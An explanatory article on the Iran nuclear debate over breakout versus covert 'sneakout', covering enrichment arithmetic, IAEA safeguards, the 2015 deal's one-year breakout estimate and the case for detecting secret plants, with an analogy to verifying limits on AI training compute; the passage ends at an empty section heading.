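# Breakout and Sneakout: The Iran Nuclear Debate and the Problem of Hidden AI Training

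## Enrichment, inspections, the 2015 agreement and AI computing power

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the nuclear agreement reached between Iran and six powers in July 2015. Its technical annex (*Annex I*, hosted by the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS) gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) daily access, on request, to Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Those visits would have revealed little or nothing about a secret plant being built elsewhere.

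Analysts use "breakout" to mean an open or quickly noticed dash to make bomb material at declared sites, which are facilities a state has reported to the IAEA and opened to routine monitoring. "Sneakout" means making the material secretly at undeclared facilities. Much of the public argument in 2015 was about breakout, but soon after the signing Nephew wrote in *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program* that experts generally worried most about a covert program.

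Real cases can fall between breakout and sneakout. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked its nuclear sites, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Eight months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it was running, according to an agency report that Cyprus Mail (2026) described.

People who propose international limits on AI development face a similar choice between monitoring the data centers that governments declare and searching for undeclared ones.

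### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium consists of two isotopes, or atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235). Of the two, only U-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most power reactors need fuel with a share of up to about 5%, while bomb designers prefer 93%. Uranium is low-enriched below 20%, high-enriched from 20% upward, and weapons-grade at around 90%. Iran's best-known stock, at 60%, is high-enriched but not weapons-grade.

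The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually with gas centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into a cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas so little that engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them into cascades. Each centrifuge passes its richer gas to the next and its poorer gas back to the previous one. Enriched uranium comes out at one end of the cascade and depleted uranium, called "tails", at the other.

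In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates how much uranium enrichment requires, using the fact that no atoms are lost in the process. If the feed, product and tails have U-235 shares xf, xp and xt, then each kilogram of product needs (xp − xt)/(xf − xt) kilograms of feed. With natural uranium as feed and tails at 0.3%, a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kg of natural uranium, and a kilogram of 93% material takes 232 kg.

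Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort of sorting. One kilogram of product takes V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf) SWU, where F and T are the kilograms of feed and tails and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). A kilogram of 5% uranium takes 7.29 SWU and a kilogram of 93% uranium takes 202, whatever machinery is used. The machinery determines how long the job takes. A modern commercial centrifuge delivers around 50 SWU a year, and Iran's oldest type delivers at most about one.

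Most newcomers are surprised by how the enrichment work is divided among the stages. The table traces one kilogram of 93% uranium back through the earlier stages, using Holdren's assumptions; the 20% row comes from the same formula.

| U-235 share | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 93% | Share of the total work already done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 | 0% |
| 5% | 19.7 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 | 90% |
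| 60% | 1.55 | 97% |
| 93% | 1 | 100% |

The middle column explains the right-hand one. At the start the centrifuges have to push a great bulk of uranium-238 out of the way, and by 20% nearly all of that bulk has gone. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) makes the point with gumballs. Natural uranium is 993 blue balls and 7 red ones. Taking away 860 blue balls brings the mixture to 5% red, taking away another 105 brings it to 20%, and after that only 27 more have to go to reach roughly 90%. (The picture leaves out the red balls that a real plant loses in its tails.)

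Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts 60% uranium about 99% of the way to weapons-grade, while Holdren puts it at 97%. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions. Goldston uses a target of 90% rather than 93%, and Goldston's figure of 564 SWU for bringing Iran's whole stock to weapons-grade matches the formula if the waste contains about 20% U-235, whereas Holdren assumes 0.3%. A state in a hurry, with plenty of 60% material, might well accept the richer waste.

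Enriching uranium for ordinary reactor fuel is already most of the work of enriching it for a bomb, which is why limits on Iran had to cover the size of its stockpile as well as the enrichment level. Holdren calculates that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, the output of some 2,900 commercial centrifuges. The same centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design. They would draw only about 2 megawatts of electricity, so a far smaller plant, built for a bomb or two a year, would not necessarily stand out by its power use.

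### Safeguards and Iraq's hidden program

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The standard contract, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, follows a model text from 1971. The state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then audit the accounts, measure the material, and install seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect promptly if a "significant quantity" goes missing. For high-enriched uranium, that is an amount containing 25 kg of U-235.

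Inspections under safeguards agreements have worked well for declared material. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, know of no significant diversion under such an agreement. Their criticism is that inspectors checked that everything on the state's list was where it should be, but paid almost no attention to whether the list was complete.

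Some of that was habit, but the text of the agreement also had gaps. Routine visits took inspectors only to "strategic points" inside declared facilities, not to neighboring buildings. Most of the accounting did not cover uranium at an early stage of processing, before it was pure enough for fuel or enrichment. States did not have to report trade in centrifuges or other equipment. The rules also allowed a government to build an entire enrichment plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency had a right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but officials came to regard this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case.

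Iraq used nearly all of these gaps. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center twice a year and saw little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they learned that Iraqi scientists had used the rest of the site to separate plutonium and to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Elsewhere, Iraq had a production-scale enrichment plant at Tarmiya and was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, which it had no firm duty to report yet under the 180-day rule.

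Iraq also turned out to have a separate supply of uranium. Thorne, who served on the inspection team, puts the unreported total at nearly 400 tonnes, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared its imports of ore concentrate from Niger and Portugal, and they stress the more than 100 tons it made from its own ore. The accounts are hard to reconcile on the imports, but they agree on the domestic production, which matters more here because the IAEA had no effective way to follow that uranium from the mine into a secret plant.

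Better intelligence alone might not have helped. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip, since it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Special inspections then proved weak in 1993, when the agency demanded one at two suspected waste stores in North Korea, and North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty.

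The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol as a remedy in May 1997. A state that adopts it must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on its manufacture and export of specialized equipment. According to the IAEA's overview, inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They may also take environmental samples outside declared locations to look for traces of uranium work.

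States can choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, and its reporting lists leave out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Even so, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, while the system with the protocol has had no known major failure. However, that record would not include a plant that nobody has found.

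### The 2015 agreement

Iran made the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. The agreement cut Iran's installed centrifuges to 6,104, all of the oldest type. For 10 years, only 5,060 of these could enrich uranium, all at Natanz. The other 1,044 stayed at Fordow, where Iran could neither enrich uranium nor keep nuclear material for 15 years. For the same 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, and inspectors kept their right of daily access to Natanz. Monitoring was to last 20 years for key centrifuge parts and 25 for uranium ore concentrate. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and accepted a timetable for settling disputes over access to suspected sites. The Arms Control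 Association's *Appendix D* explains that the limits on centrifuges and uranium were together meant to keep Iran at least a year away from one bomb's worth of uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

### AI chips and training runs

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, whereas data and code are easy to copy. A handful of companies also dominate key steps in making chips.

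The chips are specialized processors descended from those that draw graphics in video games. Companies install thousands of them in data centers, large buildings that supply power and cooling. They link the chips so that they work as a single machine. The most computationally demanding step in developing a model is the training run, in which the chips process vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers, or "weights", that determine the model's behavior.

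Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the duration. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousand would need two and a half years for the same run. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power.

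An agreement capping training would forbid runs above a set number of FLOP, either outright or without permission. Baker's example is a rule requiring advance approval from an independent safety auditor for any run above a high threshold. Breakout would mean carrying out a forbidden run in a declared data center. Sneakout would mean using covert compute, which is chips that a party holds and uses without declaring them.

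FLOP would play roughly the same role in such an agreement as SWU does in a nuclear one, since both measure work regardless of the machine that does it. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, but the FLOP needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers find better algorithms. A fixed cap would gradually permit more dangerous models, so Baker suggests revising the threshold over time.

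No agreement of this kind exists. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it is a law rather than an arms control agreement, and it does not forbid the training. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The same deal included a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

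## Breakout time and what the one-year figure measured

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break its limits, to get enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months in *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, its April 2015 outline of the deal, and said the deal would lengthen it to at least a year for at least ten years.

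### Where the clock stops

At the end of its breakout time, Iran would have about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas but no weapon. It would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, build the explosives around it and fit the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association expects that work to take several months or longer, and thinks Iran could hide it more easily than enrichment.

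Leaving this work out of the definition made little difference to the estimated total. In 2015 US intelligence agencies judged that the work would take Iran about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). But they assumed that Iran would build the rest of the bomb while its centrifuges were running, so the total was still about a year.

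Breakout time is easy to confuse with the total time needed to build a bomb. In May, The Express Tribune (2026) reported a US intelligence estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to make the uranium and build a bomb. Israel National News called the same figure Iran's "breakout time".

The definition also covers only one bomb, and writers on both sides of the 2015 debate doubted that Iran would want just one. A former US official who defended the deal argued in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that a state with a single crude device invites a preemptive attack and has no secure way to retaliate. A critical essay from a US think tank, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), adds that Iran would use up its only bomb by testing it. The essay therefore distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, for one bomb's worth of uranium,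 from "effective" breakout time, for enough uranium to be reasonably sure of having a usable weapon.

Making material for several bombs can take much longer than making enough for one. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020), published after Iran had rebuilt its stock of low-enriched uranium, estimated that 6,104 of Iran's oldest centrifuges would need at least 2.3 months to make material for one bomb and at least 3.5 years for five. The existing stock might be enough for the first bomb, but Iran would have to make most of the feed for the others from natural uranium.

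### The calculation

Analysts usually take 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% as enough for one bomb. With natural uranium as feed and tails at 0.3%, each kilogram requires 193 separative work units (SWU), or about 4,800 SWU in all. If each of the 5,060 permitted IR-1 centrifuges delivers 0.9 SWU a year, together they deliver about 4,550 SWU a year. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb would then take about 1.05 years, or roughly 13 months.

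These inputs can all vary. The IAEA's significant quantity counts only the U-235, so it comes to about 28 kg of 90% uranium, and using that figure adds more than a month to the breakout time. But a good designer might need only half as much. Iran could also leave more U-235 in the waste, or tails. With tails at 0.4% U-235, the work falls to 170 SWU per kilogram, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, which uses a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. That would save Iran about six weeks but require a third more natural uranium.

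The low-enriched uranium that Iran could keep shortens the time further. Its 300 kg of gas would contain about 203 kg of uranium at 3.67%. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* calculates, in a simplified model of the deal, that each kilogram takes about 4.7 SWU to make. The stock therefore represents about 950 SWU of work already done. Subtracting that from the 4,800 SWU leaves a little over ten months of enrichment.

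Breakout takes longer when centrifuges perform poorly. In *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) calculated the IR-1's performance from 96 days of Iranian production, when 9,400 machines turned 8,345 kg of natural uranium gas into 754 kg of low-enriched gas. That is about 1.0 SWU per machine per year by the weight of the gas, but only 0.7 by the weight of the uranium in it. Analysts use both units, which are easy to confuse. The 4,800 SWU in the calculation above counts only uranium, so the matching figure for that period is 0.7.

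| Output per IR-1 (SWU a year) | Natural uranium only | With the permitted stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 13 months |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2.0 (roughly the design figure) | 6 months | 5 months |

Iran had never come close to the bottom row in regular operation. It could in theory have been deliberately running its machines below capacity, but the Brookings author thought this unlikely because Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly.

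With the permitted stock, the middle rows come out at nine or ten months rather than twelve. Part of the difference comes from how Iran had piped its cascades at Natanz. They were set up to make reactor fuel and would produce weapons-grade uranium inefficiently unless technicians rearranged them. The model in *Coming Up Short* gives nine months of enrichment, and the post gets closer to a year by allowing time for this rearrangement, with some acknowledged hand-waving. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, also attributes the official figure to the IR-1's observed performance and the existing layout of the cascades.

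Quite different inputs can also produce a one-year estimate. Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives exactly one year for 5,060 machines, but its figures imply about 0.79 SWU per machine and only 4,000 SWU per bomb. Agreement on one year is therefore weak evidence that anyone had the inputs right.

### Detection time plus response time

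Whether a year is long enough depends on what other governments could do in that time. The target follows the rule that breakout time must be longer than detection time plus response time. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other parties are confident enough of it to act. Response time is how long they then need to stop it.

Levi (2011), in *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities*, estimated how much warning different responses to a breakout would require. The United States could bomb known enrichment plants with as little as two weeks' warning, but would much prefer two or three months to gather diplomatic support and move defenses into the region. Economic pressure would need at least six months to have a real chance of working.

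The best figures on detection time come from Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. If Iran did not try to hide its work, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide it, inspectors might depend on laboratory analysis of environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round to confirm them would take at least another month.

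Suppose inspectors visit once a month and Iran starts its dash the day after they leave. They find out 30 days later, and governments take another month to confirm the finding and agree that it is a violation. If the breakout time is 12 months, governments still have ten months to try sanctions and, if those fail, air strikes, but if it is two months, they have no time left. Daily inspections would save about a month in either case. The extra month hardly matters when the breakout time is a year, but when it is two months, it gives governments time for air strikes, though not for sanctions.

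Monthly inspections can be too infrequent to catch a breakout if a country has a large enough stock of uranium enriched to 20%. Levi calculated that with about 250 kg of it, and no more centrifuges than it was running in 2010, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in around three weeks, so it could plausibly finish between two inspections.

Levi also points out that a military response may have an earlier deadline. Iran could start enriching uranium at Natanz and then move the partly enriched material to an unknown site, where bombers could not target it. A government that relies on air strikes would therefore have useful warning only until the material leaves Natanz.

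Some critics thought a year was too short, and others doubted that the extra time would help. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* argued from the previous eleven years of dealing with Iran that governments would need more than a year to detect a violation and respond. Crisis Group thought that US forces in the Persian Gulf could strike within days, so it made little practical difference whether breakout took six months or 24. FPRI's essay questioned whether Iran would ever turn back in the middle of a dash for a bomb, and suggested that the prospect of a prompt attack might deter Iran better than that of a long negotiation.

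Much of this disagreement is about which response to plan for. A few months is plenty if only air strikes would work. A year makes sense for governments that want to try sanctions first, since it allows three months to uncover a concealed violation, six for economic pressure, and three for delay and argument. James Jeffrey, a former US ambassador, called the agreement bad but accepted this reasoning. He wrote in *Iran Nuclear Deal Offers Shaky Compromise* (2015) that the longer breakout time gives other countries the chance to reimpose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force.

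### Why negotiators chose this number

Glaser and colleagues write that in 2014 the negotiators appeared to be discussing limits that would give a breakout time of six to 12 months. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), a former official of the US nuclear security agency writes that the American team had guidance to seek a breakout time of one year and maintain it for a decade or more.

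Breakout time was attractive because it summarized several limits in one number, so the two sides didn't have to argue about each limit separately. The Defense One author compares the number of centrifuges, their type, the size of the stock and its enrichment level to sliders. A negotiator can raise one and lower another without changing the breakout time. The permitted 300 kg of gas holds about as much separative work as 1,050 IR-1s deliver in a year, so allowing Iran a second 300 kg would shorten the breakout time roughly as much as allowing it 1,050 more machines.

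The measure was also unclassified, so officials could use it in public. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" what the negotiators wanted. FPRI's essay quotes Gary Samore, who had been President Obama's arms control coordinator, as saying that the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and allies.

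The one-year breakout time was always temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* notes that Obama acknowledged it would shrink almost to zero by about year 13 of the deal, when Iran could use advanced centrifuges.

### How much precision the figure could bear

The one-year figure was well supported for the declared program. IAEA inspectors had reported on the IR-1 centrifuge for years, and the United States could test its assumptions on a working cascade of the same machines, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Counting only one bomb also made the estimate cautious, since a state that wanted several would need longer.

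The one-year figure was most reliable as a comparison with the breakout time without the deal. If every IR-1 performed 20% better than analysts believed, both times would shrink by about a sixth, and the deal would still have multiplied the breakout time by four or more. A negotiator choosing between two packages of limits needs that ratio more than the exact number of months.

The one-year figure was much shakier as a forecast. Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 machines and 500 kg of low-enriched gas. FPRI's essay cites a calculation by the Institute for Science and International Security that gave a full year for 6,000 machines and the same amount of gas. The difference in machines explains only about half a month of that gap. Heinonen said that outsiders needed to know which assumptions the US government had used. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*,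 by Albright and Burkhard of the Institute, gave a central estimate of 3.8 months for Iran's breakout time as of February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. A proportionally wide range around one year would run from about ten months to fourteen and a half.

Part of the uncertainty came from Iran's choice of when to start. Middle East Forum's *Nuclear Creepout* points out that Iran had to keep selling or diluting new low-enriched uranium to stay under 300 kg. If it started its breakout after something like a plant breakdown had let the stock rise, it could save about a month.

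Surplus centrifuges were a bigger problem. Under the deal some 13,000 went into monitored storage, and critics argued that Iran would reinstall them as soon as it broke out. The Brookings author agreed that Iran would try, but said that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges is slow. Iran had added just over 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the year after. He added that inspectors would notice quickly, but that is less reassuring in an open dash, when Iran has already accepted being detected. If Iran reinstalled IR-1s at a steady 5,000 a year from the first day, each delivering 0.9 SWU, breakout time would fall from 13 months to about nine.

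All of these estimates start from a count of centrifuges and are only as accurate as that count. Levi says his scenarios for the known plants assume no significant hidden facilities. The official one-year estimate did not account for a covert program either, according to the Congressional Research Service. Heinonen wanted the IAEA to establish how many centrifuges Iran had, and where, before anyone relied on the one-year estimate. According to FPRI's essay, he had warned in 2014 that Iran could have thousands of newer IR-2m centrifuges, or the parts for them, outside its declared plants.

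That was only a possibility, but at his figure of 5 SWU a year each, 1,000 IR-2ms would do more work than all the machines that the deal allowed to enrich uranium. Running alongside those machines, they would cut the breakout time from 13 months to six. If they were instead installed in an undeclared building with their own supply of natural uranium, they could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a year while nothing changed at Natanz.

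## The argument that a secret plant was the greater danger

By 2014 many Western officials thought that if Iran wanted a bomb, it would build a secret enrichment plant rather than misuse the ones that inspectors visited. In July Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiating team, told senators that a good deal had to cut off a "covert pathway" as well as the uranium and plutonium ones (*Testimony of Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs Wendy Sherman*, 2014). Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014) reported that by September the six powers had shaped their demands to prevent a "sneak-out".

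In November, James Acton (2014), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reached a more controversial conclusion in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* He argued that the United States should compromise on the number of centrifuges at Natanz in return for better ways of finding a secret plant.

### What counts as sneakout

In its pure form, sneakout needs a second supply chain that inspectors know nothing about. Iran would secretly mine or import uranium, then turn it into gas and enrich it at undeclared facilities. Gary Gambill of the Middle East Forum points out that a covert program is useful mainly because other countries find it harder to stop. It could still succeed if they learned of a plant before the bomb was ready, because they could not bomb the plant without knowing where it was.

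Diversion means secretly removing material from a declared plant. Such a plant is full of seals and cameras, so diversion is about as likely to be detected as a breakout.

In a hybrid, Iran makes low-enriched uranium gas at a known plant, then diverts it to a secret plant for further enrichment. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, calls this a variant of sneakout in his fact sheet for the Washington Institute. The secret plant can be much smaller than one starting from natural uranium because most of the enrichment work is already done. With tails at 0.7%, raising 3.67% uranium to 90% takes about 53 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, or 1,300 SWU for one bomb, compared with 4,800 from natural uranium.

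Fordow, the enrichment plant that Iran dug into a mountain near Qom, might have worked this way. Iran built it for about 3,000 centrifuges, and Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute (2015) puts its intended capacity at one to two bombs a year. At 0.9 SWU per machine a year, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges would need 21 months to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, but could make enough for about two bombs a year from low-enriched uranium. Eisenstadt's estimate therefore holds only if the machines ran near their design output, which Iran never achieved, or if Fordow received low-enriched uranium from a plant such as Natanz.

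A hybrid also leaves uranium missing from the declared plant's accounts. One bomb would take about 1,100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, nearly four times what the 2015 deal let Iran keep.

Fordow is also a hard case for the definition of sneakout, because Iran eventually declared it. Iran resumed tunneling there in 2006 but told the IAEA only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal the plant. For that reason, Acton's description of it as an attempted sneakout seems right. A purely legal test would work less well, since the old 180-day rule let a government build a plant in secret. The Isfahan plant of 2025 poses the opposite problem, because Iran declared it but inspectors cannot monitor a plant without knowing where it is.

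Iran could also get bomb material secretly without a plant at home. Eisenstadt's Washington Institute study considers a purchase from North Korea or an Iranian plant in another country. In either case, inspectors in Iran would have no enrichment to find. The best chance of detection would be while the material was being shipped, but Eisenstadt thinks a shipment would be very hard to spot.

Creepout is Gambill's term for wearing down the limits in small steps, each too minor to provoke a severe response. The steps may be open or secret, and some may be legal.

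### Acton's case for more transparency and fewer centrifuge cuts

When Acton wrote, the talks had stalled. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and refused to dismantle any, while the United States and its partners wanted it to run a few thousand at most.

Inspectors watched Iran's declared sites so closely, Acton reasoned, that they would very probably notice the loss of even a small amount of enriched uranium. Governments that want a bomb know this, so they work in secret. The IAEA had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had concealed nuclear work that they had a duty to report, and none had brazenly tried to divert declared material. Secret enrichment plants are also harder to detect than diversion from declared sites. Acton concluded that better means of finding such plants would be more valuable than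 deep cuts in the number of centrifuges at Natanz. They might also be easier to negotiate, since Iran's supreme leader seemed to have left his negotiators little room to compromise on centrifuge numbers.

Acton wanted Iran to accept the Additional Protocol and several further measures. Inspectors would be allowed to take environmental samples from any publicly accessible place, monitor the non-nuclear materials used to make uranium gas, and interview Iranian scientists without minders.

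### Would inspectors have stopped open cheating?

Inspectors at Natanz would probably have caught a breakout quickly, but governments would still have needed time to stop it. At a December 2014 hearing, David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran's breakout time was about two months and that cutting its centrifuges to 10,000 IR-1s would raise it only to about three (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 2015). Heinonen thought confirming a concealed violation would itself take at least three months.

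Open cheating was therefore a bad choice for Iran only if breakout was slow, or if other governments were ready to bomb within days. The first condition depended on the limits that Acton was willing to relax.

There was still some room for a trade. Albright's institute thought a six-month breakout time would be adequate under certain conditions. With its stock of low-enriched gas held to 300 kg, Iran could have run roughly 8,500 IR-1s and still been six months from a bomb's worth of uranium. That is about 3,400 more than the deal eventually allowed Iran to use for enrichment.

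### Do governments prefer secrecy?

One of Acton's six violators, Iraq, did plan to divert declared material. According to Albright's *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), Iraq's leaders ordered scientists in mid-August 1990, shortly after invading Kuwait, to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, cites an IAEA estimate that the extraction would have yielded about 25 kg, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Iraq meant to take the fuel just after a routine inspection in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Allied bombing halted the work in January 1991.

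Acton's claim holds if it covers only diversions that a government carried out. But Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on secret enrichment, and its plants were still far from producing bomb material when war approached. A government that prefers secrecy may turn to its declared material if its secret program is not ready in time.

The list of six is also a biased sample. The IAEA usually finds a country in violation for failing to report something, so most violators will be countries that hid things. Eisenstadt names Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea as countries that made bomb material at known sites. Pakistan and South Africa were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time and did not have to accept inspections everywhere. North Korea, which Acton lists among the countries that hid things, is also the only treaty member to have attempted an overt breakout, according to another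 Washington Institute study.

Iraq launched its secret enrichment effort after Israel bombed a reactor in 1981 that Iraq had bought from France in 1976. The reactor would have been under safeguards. Albright's history describes the prevailing view that Iraq wanted to use it, or a secret copy, to make plutonium for weapons, though Iraq denied this. The head of the enrichment effort later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. After the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis expected something similar, and told Salem, in *Analyst*, that "stealth, not speed" would matter most to Iran.

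Comparisons across more countries also suggest that governments hide because they are vulnerable. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2016) identifies four ways to pursue a bomb: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful ally protects the program. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb* explains that the sprinters included the United States and Russia, which were too strong for anyone to stop. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang classes Iran as a hedger, a country that builds up the ability to make a bomb but leaves the decision for later.

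All this supports Acton's prediction as long as inspections are strict and breakout is slow. It gives much less reason to expect Iran to keep choosing secrecy if those conditions change.

Albright thought that circumstances had already changed by 2014. US intelligence agencies had judged in 2007, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use covert facilities to make bomb material. Albright told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iran had few centrifuges then, and that the exposure of Fordow in 2009 had made Russia more critical and made it easier for other countries to agree on damaging sanctions. He now expected Iran to take the safer course of expanding its declared program, which it could defend as civilian, and to decide later whether to misuse those plants, build secret ones or do both. He wanted a deal to block every route, because negotiators might guess wrong about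 which one Iran would take.

### How hard is a secret plant to find?

Acton's claim that a secret plant would be hard to detect was better supported. Iran Watch calculates that Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges need about 32,000 square feet, roughly the area of two hockey rinks. Centrifuge plants also use little electricity. Sensors might pick up electromagnetic signals or leaked uranium, but Eisenstadt's Washington Institute study puts their range at a few hundred meters to a few kilometers, and less if the operators shield the plant well. Anyone using them would therefore already need a good idea of where to look.

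A secret plant may still be discovered. US intelligence learned of both Natanz and Fordow several years after work on them began, but several years before they started operating. According to a brief published by Brandeis University, leaks and espionage foiled Iran's earlier attempts to hide plants. Acton's own recommendations make sense only if a secret plant is hard but possible to find.

### Do limits on declared centrifuges also slow a secret program?

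Acton treated centrifuge cuts mainly as protection against breakout. Albright argued that limits on manufacturing and research would also restrict a covert program, which needs parts and a workable design. JINSA, a US security think tank, said in a brief that research limits would be crucial to preventing sneakout, because better centrifuges make enrichment easier to hide. To make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, a secret plant would need more than 5,300 IR-1 centrifuges or about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2ms.

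The stock limit also helps, because a hybrid plant needs far more low-enriched gas than Iran could legally keep. Eisenstadt adds that a covert program is harder to spot amid the background "noise" of a large declared industry.

These arguments give less support to a low limit on the number of IR-1s running at Natanz. Inspectors count those machines, so Iran could hardly move hundreds of them to a secret site unnoticed. Cutting their number from 8,500 to 5,060 would lengthen breakout time by several months but would do little to slow a secret plant with its own machines and uranium. Acton's trade was therefore reasonable for operating IR-1s, but it would have been dangerous if it had also covered advanced centrifuges, the factories that make them or the uranium stock.

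A bigger objection is that Iran could withdraw its transparency. It followed the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006. Albright warned senators that Iran had dropped cooperation with the IAEA before, sometimes rapidly. Rebuilding thousands of centrifuges takes much longer than turning inspectors away. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Inspections* complained that analysts who stressed inspections over deep cuts did so partly because Iran's leaders were more likely to accept inspections. Acton had openly presented that as an advantage.

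Negotiators got Iran both to give up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and to accept monitoring beyond the Additional Protocol. Iran therefore had more room to compromise on centrifuge numbers than Acton had thought.

### The same argument for and against the deal

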